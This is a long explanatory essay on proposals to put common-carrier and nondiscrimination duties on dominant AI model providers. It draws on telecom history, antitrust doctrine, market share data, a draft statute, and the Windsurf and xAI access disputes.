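# Common-carrier and nondiscrimination duties for dominant AI model providers

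## What an access duty is and where the idea comes from

An access duty is a legal obligation to let other businesses use something they depend on, such as a railroad or a telephone network, on terms the owner does not fully control. The best-known example in English and American law is common carriage, which required railroads, telegraph companies and telephone companies to serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms. Several legal scholars and policy groups now want comparable duties for the companies that sell access to the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many software businesses build their products on these companies' models, and they increasingly face competing products from the companies themselves.

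### How companies sell access to a model

The models in question are foundation models, large AI models that are trained on broad data and can serve as the base for many products. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, place them third from the bottom in a stack of four layers. The bottom layer is hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the smallest circuits. The second layer is the cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power from large data centers. Model providers, in the third layer, use that computing power to train and run foundation models. The top layer is applications, the products most people use, such as chatbots or programs that draft patents.

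A provider can open its model to others in two ways. It can publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Or it can keep the weights and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. For example, when a user types a question into a startup's customer-service bot, the startup's software adds its own instructions, sends the whole text to the provider, and gets back an answer computed on machines the startup doesn't control. The provider usually bills by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. Because the startup never holds a copy of the model, the provider can raise the price, cap the number of requests, slow the responses or close the account, and the startup can do little except move to another model.

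Providers also run applications. OpenAI sells both API access and ChatGPT. Google has a business at every layer, from its chips to its chatbot. Anthropic sells its Claude models to coding startups and competes with them for customers through its own coding agent, Claude Code. Narechania and Sitaraman write that a provider in that position could favor its own application by charging outsiders more, giving its own team better versions early, or refusing to serve rivals. They grant that tight integration across layers may also have benefits. *Net Neutrality for AI*, a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, opens with Anthropic's 2025 decision to cut off the coding startup Windsurf.

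### Five duties that share a name

People who want the law to treat model providers "like common carriers" may mean any of five obligations. These obligations have separate histories, and a legislature can impose one without the others.

The oldest access duty is the duty to serve, which obliges a business to accept any customer who meets its published terms. Under English common law, an innkeeper with a free room could not turn away a traveler who was ready to pay. Lawyers called innkeeping and other trades with this duty public callings. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, reports that some scholars trace common carriage to the sixteenth- and seventeenth-century law of public callings, while one federal judge traces it to fifteenth-century ferries. The duty has never covered every use of a service. American courts let telephone companies cut off lines that customers used for illegal gambling,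 and in 1949 one court thought it unreasonable to refuse service to a person of bad character but not to refuse a criminal use of the telephone.

A nondiscrimination duty requires a business to treat similarly situated customers alike in access, price and quality. Congress imposed one on railroads in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, after years in which large shippers had extracted secret rebates. The Act barred railroads from charging two customers differently for a like service at the same time, and from giving any "undue or unreasonable" preference. But the Supreme Court held in 1892 that only unjust differences broke the law, so railroads could keep separate wholesale and retail classes and offer discounts based on mileage.

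A duty to treat customers equally doesn't limit price, because a company can charge all of them the same excessive amount, so legislators have often added a duty to charge a reasonable price. The Communications Act of 1934, which put interstate telephone service under the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), imposes the two duties separately. Section 201 forbids unjust or unreasonable charges, and section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination. Under section 202, as Reid describes the case law, a complainant has to show that two customers received a like service on different terms, and the company can still defend the difference as reasonable. Courts have accepted customized packages on this basis. A rule that requires fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory (FRAND) terms limits both price and unequal treatment.

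A ban on self-preferencing forbids a company from treating its own or an affiliate's products better than those of rivals. The FCC faced this problem from the 1960s on in the Computer Inquiries, three proceedings about telephone companies and data processing. AT&T owned the lines that computer services needed, and it might want to sell computer services too. In 1980 the FCC separated "basic" transmission, which stayed under common-carrier rules, from "enhanced" services, which processed the data on its way. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary, which had to buy transmission on the same public terms as everyone else. In 1986 the FCC replaced the subsidiary requirement with rules on equal connection.

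Structural separation goes furthest, because it bans a company from owning both a platform and the businesses that depend on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from hauling goods in which they had a stake, except timber. A railroad that owns a coal mine has a reason to overcharge competing mines, and separation removes that reason.

Suppose a model provider sells access to any developer who signs up, at one published price, but gives its own coding assistant each new model two months before anyone else. It meets the duty to serve and treats its outside customers alike, but it breaches a ban on self-preferencing. Selling off the assistant would remove the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't by itself stop the provider from turning a customer down or charging one startup twice what it charges another. Narechania and Sitaraman make the same point about separated platforms in general,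 and treat equal-access rules as a complement to separation.

### Net neutrality and its defeat in court

The proposals for AI borrow most directly from the more recent dispute over internet service providers. The cable or telephone company that connects a household to the internet could slow or block services that compete with its own. Tim Wu, a law professor, coined the term "network neutrality" in 2003 for the principle that broadband companies should not discriminate in this way among the uses of their networks. The hope was that more people would launch new services if they didn't need a network owner's permission.

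The FCC spent two decades looking for a lasting legal basis for net neutrality rules. A federal appeals court rejected its action against the cable company Comcast in 2010 and overturned its first set of general rules in 2014. In 2015 the FCC adopted stronger rules that banned blocking, throttling and paid priority. These survived in court a year later, but the FCC repealed them under a new administration. It adopted rules again in April 2024, and the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck them down on January 2, 2025.

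The opinion, *In re MCP No. 185*, depends on how broadband is classified. The Communications Act allows common-carrier rules for a "telecommunications service" but not for an "information service", and the judges held that broadband companies offer only an information service. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of these terms, but a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended that deference. Unless Congress acts, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). In August 2025, four groups that had intervened in the case announced that they would not appeal, in Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025). The senior counselor of one of the four, the Benton Institute, says in Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality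 Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) that the institute still expects to bring the issue to the Supreme Court in a future case, because two other appeals courts have ruled differently.

The Sixth Circuit ruled on the FCC's authority under an existing statute, not on whether neutrality is good policy. But if broadband access falls outside the telecommunications category, an AI model almost certainly does too, and the FCC could not simply extend its old rules to model providers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator therefore asks Congress for a new rule. It would stop providers that offer an API to outsiders from unreasonably discriminating among similarly situated customers in access, speed, cost or quality, with exceptions for things like unlawful activity and security risks.

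### How far the comparison with telephones holds

Lawrence wrote *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* while he was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. He calls the analogy highly imperfect but still useful. Training a foundation model, like building a network, takes hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while serving each additional customer may cost relatively little. These costs favor a few large firms. They also mean that a provider usually gains from taking on another paying customer, so if it refuses one, the reason is probably something other than cost. But Lawrence points out that high fixed costs do not make monopoly inevitable, since the United States has three large mobile networks and several smaller ones.

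His main historical lesson is that a firm can use its control of one layer to control another. Before its breakup in 1984, AT&T's Bell System held more than 85 percent of local telephone service and 82 percent of the equipment market, and it forbade customers to attach other firms' devices to its lines. The FCC at first allowed this, even for the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 1956. In 1968 the FCC's Carterfone decision opened the network to outside equipment, and the number of equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence also credits the change with the fax machine, the answering machine and the modem. That gives the decision too much credit, since early versions of all three existed before 1968, but it did let outside firms sell such devices directly to telephone users. He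 sees a parallel risk that model providers will use restrictive licenses to hold back independent applications.

The comparison with telephone companies is imperfect because two of them carry the same call about equally well, while two AI models may differ a great deal at writing the same program. Losing access to the best model can therefore hurt a coding startup even when several others are for sale. These differences also make a nondiscrimination duty harder to apply, because someone has to decide which services are "like". AI models also change faster than telephone networks. Lawrence notes that OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while telephone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade.

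Scarce computing capacity is another difficulty. Answering a single request takes few resources compared with training, but Narechania and Sitaraman stress that answering millions takes substantial resources, and a model that works for hours on one coding task uses far more computing than a short chat does. When chips run short, giving one customer access leaves less for others. Older carriage laws dealt with shortages. New York's telegraph statute of 1848 required companies to send messages in the order they received them, but let them arrange for newspapers to go first. The FCC's 2015 rules allowed "reasonable network management", judged case by case. Lawmakers or regulators can still impose an access duty when capacity is scarce, but they have to decide which customers wait.

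AI models differ from telephone networks most in what the customer buys. A telephone network transmits other people's words, whereas a model composes its own answer, and the provider's training choices affect what the model will write and what it will refuse to write. A model provider therefore cannot disclaim interest in the content as plausibly as a telephone company could. As a result, the provider can argue, as telephone companies rarely did, that an access duty interferes with its freedom of speech.

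### Reid's critique and the free-speech objection

Reid wrote mainly about social media, but his critique also applies to any attempt to settle the question by declaring model providers common carriers. He argues that "common carrier" is not a coherent legal category. Courts and scholars have looked at whether a business affects the public interest, but nearly every business does. They have looked at whether it belongs to the transportation or communications industry, but broadcasters are not common carriers, and Congress deregulated airlines and trucking. They have also looked at market power, but many carriers had competitors, and many concentrated industries, such as eyeglasses, were never subject to carriage rules.

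The remaining question is whether a firm holds itself out as serving everyone, and here the reasoning is circular. A firm that discriminates does not serve everyone, so it is not a common carrier, so it may discriminate. The FCC's 2015 rules had this gap, at least in theory, because they covered only companies that offered access to substantially all of the internet. A model provider that screens its customers and restricts what they may build could likewise argue that it is not a common carrier.

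The label also doesn't settle what a carrier must do. A federal telegraph law of 1888 required equal facilities for all, while telephone law permits reasonable differences in treatment. Cable operators, sometimes called quasi-common carriers, must reserve channels for local television stations. Reid thinks lawmakers use the term largely because they hope it will protect a law from free-speech challenges under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Texas and Florida both used it in 2021 laws that limited how social media companies could remove users' posts.

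How courts treat compelled carriage depends heavily on the medium. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized. In 1997 it upheld the channel requirement for cable. A federal appeals court upheld the 2015 net neutrality rules, reasoning that broadband companies did not exercise editorial judgment over what they transmitted. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the cases on the Texas and Florida laws back to the lower courts, but said that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expressive activity. A model provider could argue that deciding what its model will write is at least as expressive as arranging a feed, though whether a model's output counts as the provider's speech at all is disputed.

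Congress can require equal treatment of business customers without calling the companies common carriers, however. It can specify which companies it means and what conduct it forbids, and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's proposal never uses the term "common carrier". Little is lost by omitting it, because the appeals court that ruled against Florida said that calling a law common carriage does not change the First Amendment test. Reid's position leaves room for such a statute. He asks lawmakers to decide separately whom to cover, what to require and whether the Constitution allows it, and he accepts that monopoly power can be a compelling policy reason for carriage rules even though it is a poor definition of a carrier.

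A rule of this kind also need not dictate what a model writes. A provider barred from cutting off a startup for competing with it can still sell the startup the same model, with the same built-in refusals, that it sells to everyone else. The free-speech objection therefore looks weak against rules on price, speed and access. It is stronger when a provider turns a customer away because of what the customer wants written, such as political propaganda, since a duty to serve would then require the provider to supply the model that writes a message it rejects.

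## Who counts as dominant, and the case for a rule set in advance

A legislature considering an access duty has to decide which companies to bind and whether it needs a new rule at all, since antitrust law already limits what a monopolist may do to its rivals. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a few firms dominate the AI industry and that antitrust suits will not restrain them in time. Their argument covers the whole industry, from chips to chatbots, but it is weaker for model providers than for the layers beneath them.

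### Narechania and Sitaraman's argument

The two law professors drafted their article in 2023 and published it in 2024. They begin with market concentration, citing estimates that Nvidia has between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI processors and that three companies dominate cloud computing. Their section on models discusses costs instead of giving comparable market shares. Training takes expensive chips and large amounts of good data, and websites such as Reddit have begun to charge for once-free data. They also draw on Narechania's earlier work on feedback loops, in which data from a model's users help improve the model, which then attracts more users. They expect that in many fields only one or a few foundation models will emerge.

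They also claim that this structure is stable. Models improve quickly, but the costs that keep newcomers out remain, so regulators don't need to wait for the technology to settle. Waiting also risks the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little about a technology to control it, and by the time they know enough, the industry has become too powerful.

Third, if integrated firms favor their own applications, investors may stop funding competing developers. Most of the evidence of favoritism comes from other layers of the AI supply chain and from older industries. TSMC, for example, put Apple's orders ahead of other customers' during a chip shortage.

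Narechania and Sitaraman want ex ante rules, which bind companies in advance. An antitrust suit, they argue, begins after the harm, takes years and deals with one company at a time. Judges with little technical expertise decide it, and a private plaintiff may hesitate to sue a company whose model or cloud service it still needs. Narechania and Sitaraman would also keep antitrust enforcement, and they accept that a poorly targeted rule could itself keep newcomers out.

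The article discusses model APIs only briefly, suggesting in one sentence of its proposals that nondiscrimination and equal-access rules could cover foundation models and APIs so that developers could adapt the models for new products. It describes structural separation as most useful between the cloud companies and the layers above them. Sitaraman's later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the model layer "more competitive" than chips or cloud computing. Extending the argument to model providers requires showing separately that those providers are dominant.

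### What a plaintiff would have to prove

The antitrust doctrine closest to an access duty is that of essential facilities. Under the test in *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1983 appeals court decision, a plaintiff must prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor could not feasibly duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denied the competitor access to it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided access.

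A coding startup that lost access to a provider's best model could easily prove the denial, and the provider's existing API business would show that access was feasible, unless computing capacity had run out. The startup would have much more trouble proving the first two elements, that the provider is a monopolist and that the startup can't reasonably duplicate the model. In the 1945 *Alcoa* case, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and that 33 percent was too little. Lawyers still use his numbers as a rough guide. Narechania and Sitaraman reason that most businesses can't afford to build a foundation model. The provider would answer that several companies have built one and would sell the startup access.

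Even a plaintiff who met all four conditions might lose, because the Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of one of Verizon's rivals complained that Verizon gave the rivals poor access to its local telephone network. The Court rejected the antitrust claim and said it saw no need to recognize or repudiate the essential-facilities doctrine. It reasoned mainly that forced sharing "may lessen the incentive" of the monopolist, the rival or both to invest in such facilities. An older exception might help a startup that was already a customer. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint lift ticket with a smaller competitor. *Trinko* left that decision standing but placed it near the outer limit of the law.

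*Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) dealt with the margin squeeze, in which a supplier's prices leave too little room for rivals who buy from it. Internet providers that bought wholesale lines from AT&T alleged that it charged them a high price while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court held that because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell wholesale, it had no duty to leave its rivals a margin. Suppose a model provider sells a coding assistant for $20 a month and charges a startup $18 for the model use that a typical subscriber needs. If the startup matches that $20 price, it has $2 per subscriber left for all its other costs. To bring an antitrust claim after *linkLine*, it would have to show that the provider had an antitrust duty to deal with it, or that the $20 price was predatory, meaning below cost and likely to let the provider recoup the losses once rivals had gone.

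Narechania and Sitaraman are right that current law gives a dependent developer little help. But the refusal-to-deal doctrine is narrow partly because the Supreme Court thinks many refusals should be lawful, so its narrowness alone doesn't show that Congress should go further.

### Who leads the market for model access

The longest series of market share figures comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. For *2025*, its partners Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 decision-makers at American enterprises. They asked what share of each company's AI workload ran on each model, weighted the answers by the company's scale, and checked the results against public financial information. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November 2026, has the newest figures.

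| Share of enterprise spending on model APIs | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |

The three companies' combined share rose from 88 percent in 2025 to 95 percent in 2026. Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For these three, the index is 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, up from 2,770 a year earlier. Under the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If Menlo's estimates are roughly correct, the model layer now fits the first premise of the argument much better than it did when Narechania and Sitaraman wrote. Anthropic's 55 percent is still below the share that Hand doubted was enough for a monopoly.

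OpenAI leads in other surveys. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI's share of enterprise AI spending at about 56 percent. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August 2026 survey of the platforms companies use to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Of 162 enterprises that named a primary platform, 33 percent chose OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's. That survey counts companies rather than dollars, so a bank that spends millions on Claude counts the same as a firm that spends a few thousand on GPT. A regulator identifying the dominant provider in 2026 could pick Anthropic or OpenAI, depending on the measure.

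The size of the market is also easy to misstate. Menlo's figure of $37 billion for 2025 covers all enterprise spending on generative AI. Of that, $12.5 billion went to model APIs, $19 billion to applications, and the rest to training and other infrastructure. The 2026 report gives $33 billion for the same year, which matches the earlier total minus the $4 billion for training.

### Does it matter that the leader keeps changing?

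OpenAI had half of this market in 2023. By late 2024 its share had fallen to 34 percent and Anthropic's had doubled to 24 percent, according to Menlo's report of that year, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). Anthropic overtook OpenAI within another year. Google tripled its share in two years, then lost more than half of it in one year. These shifts count against the claim of stability and the feedback-loop theory, since OpenAI's early lead in users and data did not protect its share.

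Supporters of access rules can reply that a series of short monopolies is still a problem for the businesses that depend on each one. If a startup loses access to the best coding model this year, its customers may have left by the time a different provider takes the lead in two years. The lead can also change faster than a court can rule. A suit filed against OpenAI as the dominant provider in 2023 could easily have reached judgment after Anthropic had passed it. A rule that named OpenAI in 2023 would have been just as out of date, so a statute needs a test for dominance that covers new leaders and stops covering former ones.

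Figures on switching give the reply some support. In a mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical decision-makers, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that only 11 percent had changed vendors in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. A leader can lose share without losing many customers if the market grows fast enough, as this one did when API spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about half a year. The rapid changes in market leadership may therefore mostly reflect where new spending went. They don't show that existing customers can leave easily, although Menlo Ventures describes switching as relatively easy and says that most teams choose to stay.

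A stronger version of the case for regulation is that model provision is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. If training a model costs F and each unit of use costs c, a single firm serving total demand Q spends F + cQ. Two firms with comparable models spend 2F + cQ, duplicating the training cost. The fixed costs are large. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's findings, gives annualized figures of $102.5 billion for model development and $176.8 billion for enterprise deployment, or 58 cents of development for every dollar that businesses spend on using AI.

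However, the formula assumes that the models are interchangeable and that competition doesn't improve them. Claude took customers from GPT largely because programmers found it better at writing code, so paying to train a second model did have a benefit. The evidence since 2023 fits an oligopoly with a changing leader better than a natural monopoly, though a further rise in training costs could reduce the number of firms able to compete.

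### Open-weight models as an escape

A company that has published a model's weights can't later cut off a developer who has downloaded them. So if open-weight models are good enough to replace a provider's own, they limit what that provider can gain by mistreating its customers.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will break up the industry. Some "open" models have restrictive licenses. Meta, for example, requires licensees to get its approval before serving more than 700 million users. Developers also still need chips and cloud services to run the models, and large companies can release free software to strengthen their own position, as Google did with Android. These are good reasons to think that open weights won't weaken Nvidia or Amazon. They matter less for an access duty on model providers, because a startup that rents machines from Amazon to run an open model no longer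 needs permission from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The better objection is that open models haven't matched the leading closed ones. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures estimated that they were nine to twelve months behind. Enterprises were also reluctant to use APIs from Chinese companies, which had made many of the best open models. 岳 reports that between September 2025 and September 2026, open models' share of the tokens used by American enterprises rose from 11 to 19 percent, while their share of spending on models fell from 6 to 4 percent. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Chinese models accounted for 89 percent of the spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounted for 61 percent.

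Buyers who pay more than five times as much per token for closed models evidently don't regard open models as equivalent for that work, though many of these buyers do consider them equivalent for cheaper, routine tasks. An access duty would therefore matter most for developers whose products need a model near the frontier, coding startups above all.

### The investment objection

The reasoning in *Trinko* applies to AI with some force. A company that expects to share its best model with competitors, on terms it doesn't choose, may spend less on training the next one. Guaranteed access could also discourage competitors from developing their own models. Tully and colleagues note that the coding startup Cursor built its own model on Alibaba's open Qwen model. A firm in Cursor's position would have less reason to do that if the law guaranteed it access to a dominant provider's model.

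Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the law should also count investment by application developers. They point to the growth of internet services while the companies carrying the traffic had to follow nondiscrimination rules. They also cite economic models of "kill zones", markets that investors avoid because a dominant platform is likely to drive out any newcomer. Neither their answer nor the Court's reasoning is based on measurements from the AI industry.

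The strength of the objection depends on the duty. A nondiscrimination duty without a price limit lets a provider recover its training costs by charging every customer more. A FRAND requirement gives a regulator partial control over that return. A ban on self-preferencing stops a provider from reserving its best model for its own products, which now bring in a great deal of money. Menlo Ventures estimates that the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion. The labs' share of enterprise spending on AI coding rose from less than a quarter to about 70 percent. Either favoritism or better products could produce such a shift, but independent sales nearly tripled, which suggests that the labs have not shut outside developers out of the market.

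### Two laws that draw the line by size

Lawmakers have so far identified dominant technology companies mostly by size. Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced the latest American Innovation and Choice Online Act in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), the bill would bar large online platforms from favoring their own products or applying their terms unequally if doing so would materially harm competition. It would also bar them from using a business customer's nonpublic data to build a competing product. Replit, which sells AI coding tools, is among the bill's supporters.

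The bill covers platforms whose owner averages at least $175 billion in annual revenue and whose monthly users equal at least 34 percent of the US population over 12, or roughly 100 million people. Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold. Together with Google, they took in enterprise AI spending at an annual rate of $122.7 billion in September 2026, according to 岳. The 2022 and 2023 versions set a threshold of $550 billion in sales or market value, which a highly valued lab could meet with far less revenue. Counting individual users also suits a shopping site better than an API, which may have thousands of business customers and reach the public only through their products.

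More than 30 groups, led by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, object that the bill requires no proof of market power. They have a point about model access, because the revenue test would cover Google, which has 9 percent of API spending by Menlo's figures, but not Anthropic, which has 55 percent. The groups also cite the government's cases against Google as evidence that existing antitrust law works. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute says the bill would harm American competitiveness and innovation. NetChoice, an industry association, warns that the bill would expose useful integrated features to legal challenge. That warning also applies to AI, since a coding agent may work better when one company trains the model and builds the agent together. But Narechania and Sitaraman observe that companies can also use such technical arguments to disguise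 their commercial interests.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes thresholds for size and users, including €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, and 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation. The Act applies only to listed types of service, and generative AI is not one of them. Many respondents to a public consultation asked for fuller coverage of AI, but the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, concluded that the Act needed no amendment. None of the seven gatekeepers listed in the review is a specialist AI lab.

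The Act could still cover AI companies through its existing categories. The Commission said it would assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category that would fit a consumer product such as ChatGPT better than an API. In November 2025, the Commission had also opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should be gatekeepers, and a third into whether the Act's obligations suit cloud computing. The cloud cases may matter more to developers, because many of them reach models through a cloud company.

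The review also offers some evidence on whether ex ante rules work faster than lawsuits. Gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, and within about two years more than 40 companies had built services on the new rights to transfer data, and new app stores and messaging services had entered the market. The Commission enforces the law it was reviewing, but these changes are concrete. It argues that case-by-case antitrust enforcement would have taken significantly longer. Progress on contested obligations was slower. Of the Commission's seven investigations into possible breaches, two had ended in fines, one had closed without finding a breach, and four were still open. When Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Commission turned to ordinary antitrust law.

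## What would count as unfair discrimination

A law against discrimination has to distinguish unfair treatment from ordinary business decisions, such as volume discounts and limits on heavy users. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) contains the most detailed attempt to do this for AI models, a draft statute that accompanies the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's proposal.

### The draft statute

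The main clause forbids a provider to discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers. It covers charges, including discounts and free trials, and practices such as speed, uptime, request limits and access to new versions. Ramzanali and Rajan modeled it on section 202 of the Communications Act, so a provider could still defend a difference as reasonable and sell faster service at a higher price to anyone who wanted it. They left out section 202's separate ban on putting a particular person at an undue disadvantage, which fits the case of a provider cutting off a single startup better than the language they kept. Without that ban, the startup would have to point to a comparable customer that got better treatment, or argue that the provider had given everyone else an undue preference.

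The ban extends to customers that the provider owns, invests in or partners with, and to customers that have invested in the provider. For example, OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in Harvey, a legal startup that uses OpenAI's models, so the clause would stop OpenAI from giving Harvey better terms than other legal startups. Ramzanali and Rajan also want to cover a provider's own products, but their clause refers only to "customers". Anthropic runs Claude Code itself, without a contract or invoices, so it could argue that Claude Code isn't a customer. A final bill would need to close that gap, or the ban on self-preferencing might miss the main case, a provider favoring its own products.

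The draft then bans several practices without letting providers argue that they are reasonable. Providers may not bundle model access with a product that isn't needed to supply the model. Ramzanali and Rajan worry about providers that force customers to buy one product to get another, but their wording also covers optional bundles. A subscription that combines a chatbot with a coding agent could violate the ban.

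Under the draft, a provider may not favor itself or its affiliates when computing capacity runs short. The Federal Trade Commission found that a cloud company had put a startup's access to leading chips behind the needs of its partner, a large model provider. The draft applies the same principle to model providers, so Anthropic could not keep Claude Code fast by slowing down outside coding tools. It leaves open how a provider should divide scarce capacity among unaffiliated customers.

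A provider also may not charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once, or use nonpublic business information from a customer's app to compete with that app. A provider can see from API traffic which features users want and how fast a startup is growing, but it would often be hard to prove that it copied a feature based on that traffic rather than the startup's public product.

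Providers must publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and service quality. A startup could then check whether a competitor pays less. But three companies make nearly all the sales in this market, and published discounts would also let them watch and match each other's prices, which can keep prices high.

The draft binds anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines, whatever their revenue or market share. Its definition of a foundation model is so broad that a spam filter would probably qualify. Covering everyone avoids having to name a dominant firm in a market where the leader keeps changing. But a five-person company that sells a small translation model would have to publish every discount and could not bundle the model with its own software, even though any customer it mistreated could easily buy elsewhere. Congress could apply the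 outright prohibitions only to providers above a certain market share and the general ban to everyone.

### Was Windsurf "similarly situated"?

The draft never defines "similarly situated", and the Windsurf dispute depends on what that phrase means. Windsurf sold a coding agent that let users choose among models from several companies. By April 2025 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, news reports said the two had reached a deal. About four weeks later, Anthropic told Windsurf it was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

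Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its announcement, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, has kept online. Other companies that host Claude could supply some capacity, but not enough at such short notice. Windsurf removed the models from its free tier and cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users could still use Claude in Windsurf through their own Anthropic accounts, paying Anthropic directly. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

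When Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, a spokesperson said the company was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, told a conference on June 5 that computing capacity was limited, though more was coming from Amazon, and that Anthropic wanted to concentrate on lasting partnerships. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that the main reason was Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said.

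Ramzanali and Rajan see a further motive because Windsurf competed with Claude Code. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call the decision a "kill switch" that a dominant supplier used against a downstream competitor. Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules.

Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's deal fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed some of its technology for $2.4 billion, and the coding startup Cognition bought the rest in mid-July. Windsurf's interim chief executive announced that "we're friends with Anthropic again", VentureBeat reported. By July 16, six weeks after the cutoff became public, Windsurf's paying users again had direct access to Claude, including the newer Sonnet 4. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, as did Cognition's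 own agent, Devin, but OpenAI was no longer the buyer. The capacity shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf in particular.

A court applying the draft would probably compare Windsurf with Cursor, a competing coding startup that kept its access. Both bought the same models for the same purpose and were ready to pay. Under the approach courts have taken to section 202, the services they bought would probably count as alike, and the pending sale would matter only as a possible justification for treating the two companies differently.

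Anthropic would have a plausible justification for limiting Windsurf's access to Claude. Once OpenAI owned Windsurf, it would have had a steady supply of Claude's answers, which it could use to train its own models, and records of the tasks for which programmers preferred Claude. It might also have moved Windsurf's users to GPT, in which case Anthropic would have been reserving scarce capacity for a customer about to leave. But OpenAI had not bought Windsurf, and never did. If a supplier may act on news reports of a sale, a startup risks losing its best model as soon as a rival lab makes an offer.

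Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off under their rule, but a court would decide that under their draft. A definition could settle the question by making a customer's ownership irrelevant until a sale closes, and after that allowing restrictions that protect the provider's confidential information. The draft also has no notice requirement, which would have helped because much of the harm came from the speed of the cutoff. With 90 days' notice, Windsurf could have arranged other capacity, and OpenAI's deal to buy the company would have collapsed before the access ended.

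### xAI, Cursor and outside coding tools

In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. Anthropic had blocked xAI, a customer of its customer Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's role as a gatekeeper. Tony Wu, an xAI cofounder, told colleagues that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. He expected productivity to fall, but Storyboard18 quotes him as writing that the block would force xAI to develop its own coding products. VentureBeat cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic was enforcing its commercial terms, which bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's own API access in August 2025 on similar grounds.

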